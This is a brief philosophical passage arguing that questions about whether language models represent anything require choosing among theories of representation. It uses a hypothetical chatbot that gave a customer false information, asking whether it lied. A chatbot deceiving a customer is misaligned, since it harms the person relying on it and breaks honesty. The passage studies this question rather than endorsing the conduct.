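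If every answer depends on a theory and no theory is better than another for any purpose, then asking whether models represent anything is pointless, and the view is effectively eliminativism. If some theories are better for some purposes, we have to choose among them once we have a purpose. Suppose two auditors agree on every measurement of a chatbot that gave a customer false information, but disagree about whether it misrepresented the facts because they use different theories. To retrain it, they may only need to know which states led to the false answer and whether the chatbot responds to correction. But if they want to know whether it lied, they will have to choose a theory.
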